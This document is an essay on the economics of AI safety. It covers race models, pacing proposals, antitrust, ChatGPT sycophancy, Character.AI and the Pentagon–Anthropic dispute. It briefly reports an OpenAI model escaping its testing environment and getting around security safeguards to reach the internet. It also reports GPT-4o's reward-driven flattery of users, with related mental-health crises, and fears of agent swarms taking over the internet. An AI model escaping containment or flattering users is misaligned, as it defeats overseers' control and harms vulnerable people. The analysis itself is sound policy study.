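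Teams take fewer risks when they are less hostile to one another. In the model, if enmity between teams (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20% for five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal (µ is high), because only weak teams then take risks, and the leading team is less likely to be weak when there are more of them. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

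American AI developers seem closest to the case in which everyone's capability is public and the leader's advantage is small. Test scores and product launches show them roughly where they stand. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei described them as "rarely more than a few months apart".

The model's pessimistic result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, one team wins everything, but a real developer that launches three months late still has customers. The teams also choose only once and cannot punish a careless rival later or sign an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally, so a losing team's own caution does not protect it. However, the model leaves out everyone except the teams, and harm to outsiders was the main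 reason companies took too much risk in the launch example.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors will race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is", because the fear of coming second cancels the value of waiting. A developer that waits would still suffer from a disaster its rival caused. But the argument holds only if the rival would go ahead whatever the first developer did. If one developer's delay persuaded the other to delay, the size of the disaster would matter.

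### When caution is an advantage

Another model, *To regulate or not* (2019), instead assumes that a careless developer bears the risk of its own accident, while careful developers spend more and move more slowly. If that risk is high enough, a developer has good reason to be careful even when its rivals are not. Real accidents probably fall between the two models. A developer whose AI system caused a serious incident would lose customers and face lawsuits, but new laws and public distrust would also hurt its rivals.

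Caution can also attract business. If reliable safeguards brought in enough new customers to raise the earnings from waiting to $90 million, the threshold for L in the launch example would fall to 10/27, or about 0.37. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with airlines, which people judge partly by how long they have gone without a crash. But people "tolerate significant AI failures", he said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). As long as they do, a developer will find it hard to win customers by having fewer failures.

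Amodei thinks that competition for staff already rewards safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

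This mechanism is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worries that candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. A rival can also copy a cheap practice, such as publishing test results, much more readily than one that costs it months of sales.

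Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its November delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But traders may have been buying because of rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier promises to slow down worried some of their startup customers, which build products on the two companies' models.

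### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Both companies have rewritten their safety policies with competitors in mind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

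The clause makes sense if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, because strict safeguards on a second model would inconvenience customers and protect few people. But a second unsafe model can still add to the danger, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. If several developers adopted similar clauses, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their standards. The requirement to announce any change is important because it lets outsiders challenge OpenAI's reasons.

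Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

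In June Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that the pause would need rules for what starts and ends it, and someone to oversee it. Anthropic conceded that one company could more easily pause alone, but thought this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

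Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long pause by a company whose rivals are close behind. It is weaker for a delay of a few weeks, which a leading company can often make without losing its lead. The argument also depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge impartially. Making a promise conditional also means that a rival that might have waited can no longer count on Anthropic to wait too, unless each knows exactly what would release the other from its promise and can check whether it has happened.

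On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do.

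Amodei addressed much the same criticism twelve days later in his second essay. He wrote that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He acknowledged "a real tension" because a leading company has more influence on others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He argued that Anthropic's record justified the strategy, because it had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He thinks Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too, and he notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei also says the example works less well from there, so the dispute is over whether the added influence of leading justifies speeding up the field.

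### Keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public

Anthropic had already held back one model without waiting for its rivals. In April 2026 it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large companies and organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers could use similar models.

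Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By restricting the model's release, it also gave up whatever the public would have paid for it. The free use probably cost Anthropic less than its list price. It also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers, which made the restricted release a reasonable way to win important customers as well as a sacrifice.

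A restriction like this can protect outsiders only until other developers have models with similar abilities. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, defenders have about that long to repair their software. Later in the year, OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Amodei hopes for this sort of imitation, although OpenAI had its own reasons after the Hugging Face incident.

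### The day four rivals agreed

On 12 September 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about AI, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of his two essays. He called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development or release of more capable models. He did not want to halt training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

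Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that behaved like OpenAI's but were more capable could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps.

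1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

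*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the nine hours after Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later, Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work.

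These endorsements required little sacrifice. Every developer gains if its rivals slow down, so praise for pacing in general does not show that a company will delay its own models. Altman went further than the others. He promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026) and said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

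### China, and the suspicion of self-interest

Critics objected that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. The leading team in the race model faces the same limit, because it can slow down for safety only by as much as its lead.

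Amodei's answer was to seek agreements that would require little sacrifice from each side. ABC News describes three, in increasing order of difficulty. Countries could agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to test models before release, and to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. The comparison is weakest on verification, because missiles are much easier to count than training runs. He later welcomed White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would help with accidents but would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

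Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The former Trump official David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Some people had doubted Anthropic's sincerity before September. After the company's June statement, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

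Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the leading company set the pace. Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown would also favor the leader over a company trying to catch up, because the leader could keep its advantage while spending less to defend it. OpenAI had made a similar point in June, when it faced a proposal from its rival, writing that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

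Self-interest is a good reason to have someone else set the proposal's terms, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Sacks's challenge is a fairer test than guessing at motives, because anyone can see whether a company delays its own models.

### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, even if each could lawfully hold back alone. In the launch example, a joint delay appeals to the developers because customers cannot go elsewhere during those three months. Amodei therefore wanted the US government to grant a waiver to let developers coordinate. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

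Users sued before the developers had any such protection. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that the suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers. To win, the users would have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Four similar statements on one Saturday are some evidence of one, but they could also be separate reactions to the same essay, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not mention a particular model or date in theirs.

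If the users proved an agreement to delay, safety might be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was bad for the public. Developers could argue that a shared testing standard is not a ban on competing, but an agreed limit on how fast models improve would be much harder to defend.

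Some antitrust specialists opposed changing the law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the developers' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to organise safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss release dates could easily discuss prices too. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard would avoid this problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

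### What the developers had done by December

The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump hosted technology executives, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord encouraged checks on developers but did not commit them to slowing down.

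Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in outside evaluators. Amodei's reason was that although Anthropic's published reports on its models ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

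Evaluators can make promises between rivals more credible, although they cannot block a release. A developer is more likely to wait if someone it trusts can confirm that its competitor is waiting too. But in the race model, teams take more risks when they learn how capable their rivals are, so evaluators would help most by confirming what precautions a company had taken without revealing how far ahead or behind it was.

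OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their own work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its testing environment. In September, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped evaluating those models, and that the company said it had hurt its competitive position.

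Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November until January at the earliest, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Over the preceding months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Yicai also reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

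Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The 14-day trial is less of a burden, and customers could in principle use a new model while Anthropic's researchers waited. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would loosen as safety methods improved.

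So two leading developers slowed parts of their work, at different times and without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. That partly answers Sacks's challenge and counts against the claim that no company will ever slow down alone. But OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, which give a company reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's six-week pause is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Amodei called that length "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is about a ninth of the shorter period he thought could greatly reduce the risk.

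## Customers: what they choose, what harms them and what they pay for

A developer may lose customers to a faster rival if it delays a model, but it may also lose them if its model harms them. If customers reliably left careless companies, their departures would raise L, the share of the harm that the developer pays for in the launch example.

### When customers can make a product safer

Customers push a company to fix a fault only if they notice it, suffer from it themselves and can switch to another supplier. Suppose a million people each pay $240 a year for a chatbot with a fault that would cost $20 million to fix. Half of them notice the fault, 80% of those suffer enough from it to want to leave, and half of those can find a good replacement. So 20% of customers leave (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5), which costs the developer $48 million a year, and it fixes the fault.

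If only 10% of customers notice, 4% leave and the developer loses $9.6 million, so leaving the fault alone is cheaper over one year. Because the three shares multiply, customers put almost no pressure on a company if any one share is close to zero. For example, when a model harms only people who aren't customers, customers have little reason of their own to leave, even if they know about the harm.

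The calculation also assumes that customers dislike the fault. If they enjoy it, fixing it can cost the developer sales.

### How a flattering update reached ChatGPT's users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also became more likely to fuel people's anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The following sequence of events comes from these two accounts.

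1. OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.
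2. Engineers made many versions and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. They tried these on some users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version that employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.
3. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.
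4. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks. It had to choose between good test results and its own experts' impressions, and it launched because the users who had tried the model liked it.
5. The release was complete on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining right away. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

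The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a more specific objection than it later described.

Customers got this fault fixed within days because it was easy to see. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman had described "the last couple of" updates that way, and the company kept the March one because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

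The subtler flattery was harder for users to recognise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many crises ChatGPT caused, since hundreds of millions of people were using it and some would have become ill anyway. But some people who came to harm had been talking to it for hours every day, so they would have looked like satisfied customers in OpenAI's usage figures.

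OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one earlier.

### What people prefer and what is good for them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people like advice that makes them behave worse. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

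They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed participants' average ratings compared with critical ones.

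| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Their own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so they did not notice the sycophancy that was misleading them. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

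The effects were smallest in the live chat, which was the most realistic experiment. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in those disputes, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The researchers also compared flattery with disapproval rather than with neutral advice. They measured what people said after a single conversation, but someone who follows bad advice for months may eventually notice and leave.

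Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to stop models from flattering users, because users prefer the models that do. This argument is convincing when the flattery is subtle enough to pass as good advice. A developer can avoid rewarding flattery by measuring how users fare later as well as whether they come back, but it may lose some users to a rival that measures only whether they come back.

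### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. A team that included Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Many users hated it, complaining that it was cold and campaigning under the hashtag #Keep4o to get the old model back. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

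*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the campaign against GPT-4o's removal. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, for example for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the campaigners were angry but not what most customers thought.

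These users could see the change and were harmed by it, but they had trouble switching. Competitors offered plenty of chatbots, but none could offer GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, argues that habits built up around one model may not carry over to another, even if the new one can do the same tasks. The campaigners therefore had good reason to protest rather than leave. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested and rejected their claim that GPT-4o's successors were less empathetic, so some of what they missed may have been something else.

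Customer pressure also affected what OpenAI did next. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that complaints about the first removal had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These customers were pushing against a change that had made the product safer, although warmth need not be unsafe and customers who want it are not necessarily mistaken.

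OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was at most about 800,000 people, based on the 800 million who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users protested again and that some tried to build their own versions. This time OpenAI did not give way. The campaigners were probably as attached to the model as before, but OpenAI had much less business to lose.

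### Character.AI and its young users

On Character.AI, people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. The company made money from users' attachment to these characters, but that attachment could also harm the users. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service.

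Teenagers are poorly placed to push such a company to change. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a close friend is unlikely to see the friendship as a fault in the product, and will find it painful to switch. Parents bear much of the harm if something goes wrong, but they may never see the conversations.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and that it would limit their time until then. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. The ban removed what young users mainly came for, so customer demand is a poor explanation for it.

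Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was still losing a lot of money after making its product worse. A company with the same costs and no lawsuits might also have failed, so the bankruptcy does not show that Character.AI failed in the market because it harmed children or because it protected them.

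Character.ai's bankruptcy also put users' private conversations up for sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would look for a buyer who could keep the service running and would close it if nobody made a suitable offer. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Users had no vote in choosing the buyer, which will receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

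### What business buyers pay for

Businesses should be better than teenagers at judging a chatbot because they can test it on their own work, employ someone to measure its mistakes and negotiate a contract. Developers often say that business customers will pay for reliability and safety. That is plausible when a mistake costs the buyer money, but a business may have much less reason to pay for a model that protects other people.

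Suppose an insurer uses a model that wrongly rejects 1,000 valid claims a year, each worth $2,000, and a more reliable model would approve them all. If a customer challenges the rejection, the insurer pays the $2,000 it owed anyway and spends another $1,000 on staff time. If the customer gives up, the insurer keeps the $2,000.

If all 1,000 customers challenge the decision, the mistakes cost the insurer $1 million, and it would pay up to that much extra for the better model. If only half do, it spends $500,000 on handling challenges but keeps $1 million that it owed, so it gains $500,000. It loses money only if more than two-thirds of the customers challenge the decision. Fines or a bad reputation would lower that threshold. The insurer would gladly pay for a model that stopped it from approving fraudulent claims, because it bears their whole cost.

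Anthropic's sales don't establish whether businesses pay for safety. The company presents itself as unusually careful, sells largely to businesses and has grown very quickly, but Claude is also one of the most capable models, especially for programming, so customers may be paying for capability instead. A better test would be to compare the prices of two equally capable models with different safeguards, or to count how many customers left a developer after a serious incident.

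Some customers also seem to value speed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down worried some startups and led some subscribers to sue. A business may also see a safeguard as a defect if it sometimes interrupts legitimate work, as GPT-6 Astra's extra checks do. Businesses can still care about safety. A bank may accept slower answers in exchange for fewer leaks of its customers' data, because a leak would embarrass the bank and cost it money.

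Switching models is often harder for a business than for a person with a chat subscription. The business's staff may have spent months adapting software to one model's behaviour, and they have to test everything again if the model changes. Wu reports that in February 2026 OpenAI withdrew the continually updated version of GPT-4o that it had offered to programmers. The latest fixed version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so businesses that relied on later behaviour could not keep it. A company can prepare to switch by testing several developers' models in advance, but it pays for that testing even if it never switches.

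Large buyers can also ask a developer to compensate them if its model causes damage. That raises L without any customer having to switch, but the promise is worth only what the developer and its insurers can pay. According to Nolan's description of its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

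Governments are unusual customers because they can punish a supplier as well as stop buying from it. The US military had been using Claude under terms Anthropic had loosened for national security work. Anthropic still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of the appeals court quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

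In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and within hours OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026).

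On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered Claude's removal as soon as practical and within 180 days. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

One argument for the Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's terms is that elected governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters for how they fight wars. An army also cannot easily rely on a tool whose supplier may object to a lawful operation. But a customer's wishes are a poor guide to safety when other people bear the risk. Americans under surveillance would not have been parties to the contract. The Pentagon would have suffered from some failures of autonomous weapons, such as attacks on its own troops, but much less from other failures.

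Anthropic sued in March, calling the government's actions an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". It brought two cases because the government had relied on more than one legal power. The courts reached different results.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She left the military free to choose another supplier, but the government could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

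The Pentagon said a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government in the second case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a security risk under that law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

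Anthropic has clearly lost government work because of the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation but accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the cases end, and said that other customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

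Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation and kept growing in the next, so its total sales do not show a lasting setback. Some customers may have bought Claude because they admired Anthropic's refusal, but the figures do not distinguish them from people who simply wanted a good model, or show how much more the company would have sold without the dispute. They do show that Anthropic could afford to refuse one very powerful customer while demand from others was growing so fast. A developer that depended on the Pentagon for half its revenue would have found it much harder to refuse.

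## Employees of AI companies as a check on management

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because other customers were waiting to buy. A developer would find it harder to replace a group of its best researchers, because few people know how to train the most capable models. These researchers also often learn about a problem months before any customer does. They may therefore be able to stop a release that customers and shareholders would accept.

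### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most leave first, and those who remain complain less loudly.

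OpenAI has lost critics when employees left, and each departure may also have added a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021. Fried and Reiter write that after the board failed to remove Altman in November 2023, the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start potential competitors.

In the launch example, a developer that pays for 20% of the harm (L = 0.2) earns $14.6 million more by launching now than by waiting. Suppose 20 researchers threaten to quit if it launches, managers expect half of them to do it, and each departure would cost $2 million in lost work and recruitment. Launching would then cost an extra $20 million, so the company waits. The threat succeeds if

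number who object × chance that each leaves × cost of losing one > profit from launching early.

Employees are less likely to leave if they hold unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay for a set time. If only five of the 20 researchers would leave, the cost falls to $10 million and the company launches. Confidentiality terms reduce the number who object, because people cannot protest about risks they have not heard of. A rival ready to hire the researchers makes their threat to leave more believable, but it may then use their skills to launch something worse.

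Losing some employees hurts a company far more than losing others. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes campaigning, as a researcher there, against contracts with immigration and military agencies. He judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might listen if a few people it could hardly replace were ready to quit. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, argues that even the most valuable researchers are trying to build AI that can do their work, and will lose this leverage over their employers once it exists.

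### Google, from Project Maven to the 2026 Pentagon deal

Google's staff won their best-known victory in 2018, when thousands signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some also resigned. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and let the contract lapse in 2019. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, so the protest affected Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's capabilities.

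The pledge lasted until early 2025, when Google removed the section of its principles that excluded weapons and other uses "likely to cause harm". According to Lovely, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis denied that the removal was a compromise made to keep pursuing advanced AI. He said democracies faced serious threats and companies needed to work with governments. Protesting had also become riskier for staff. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

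During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter. They asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. The Decoder initially counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 in all by March. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, with similar demands.

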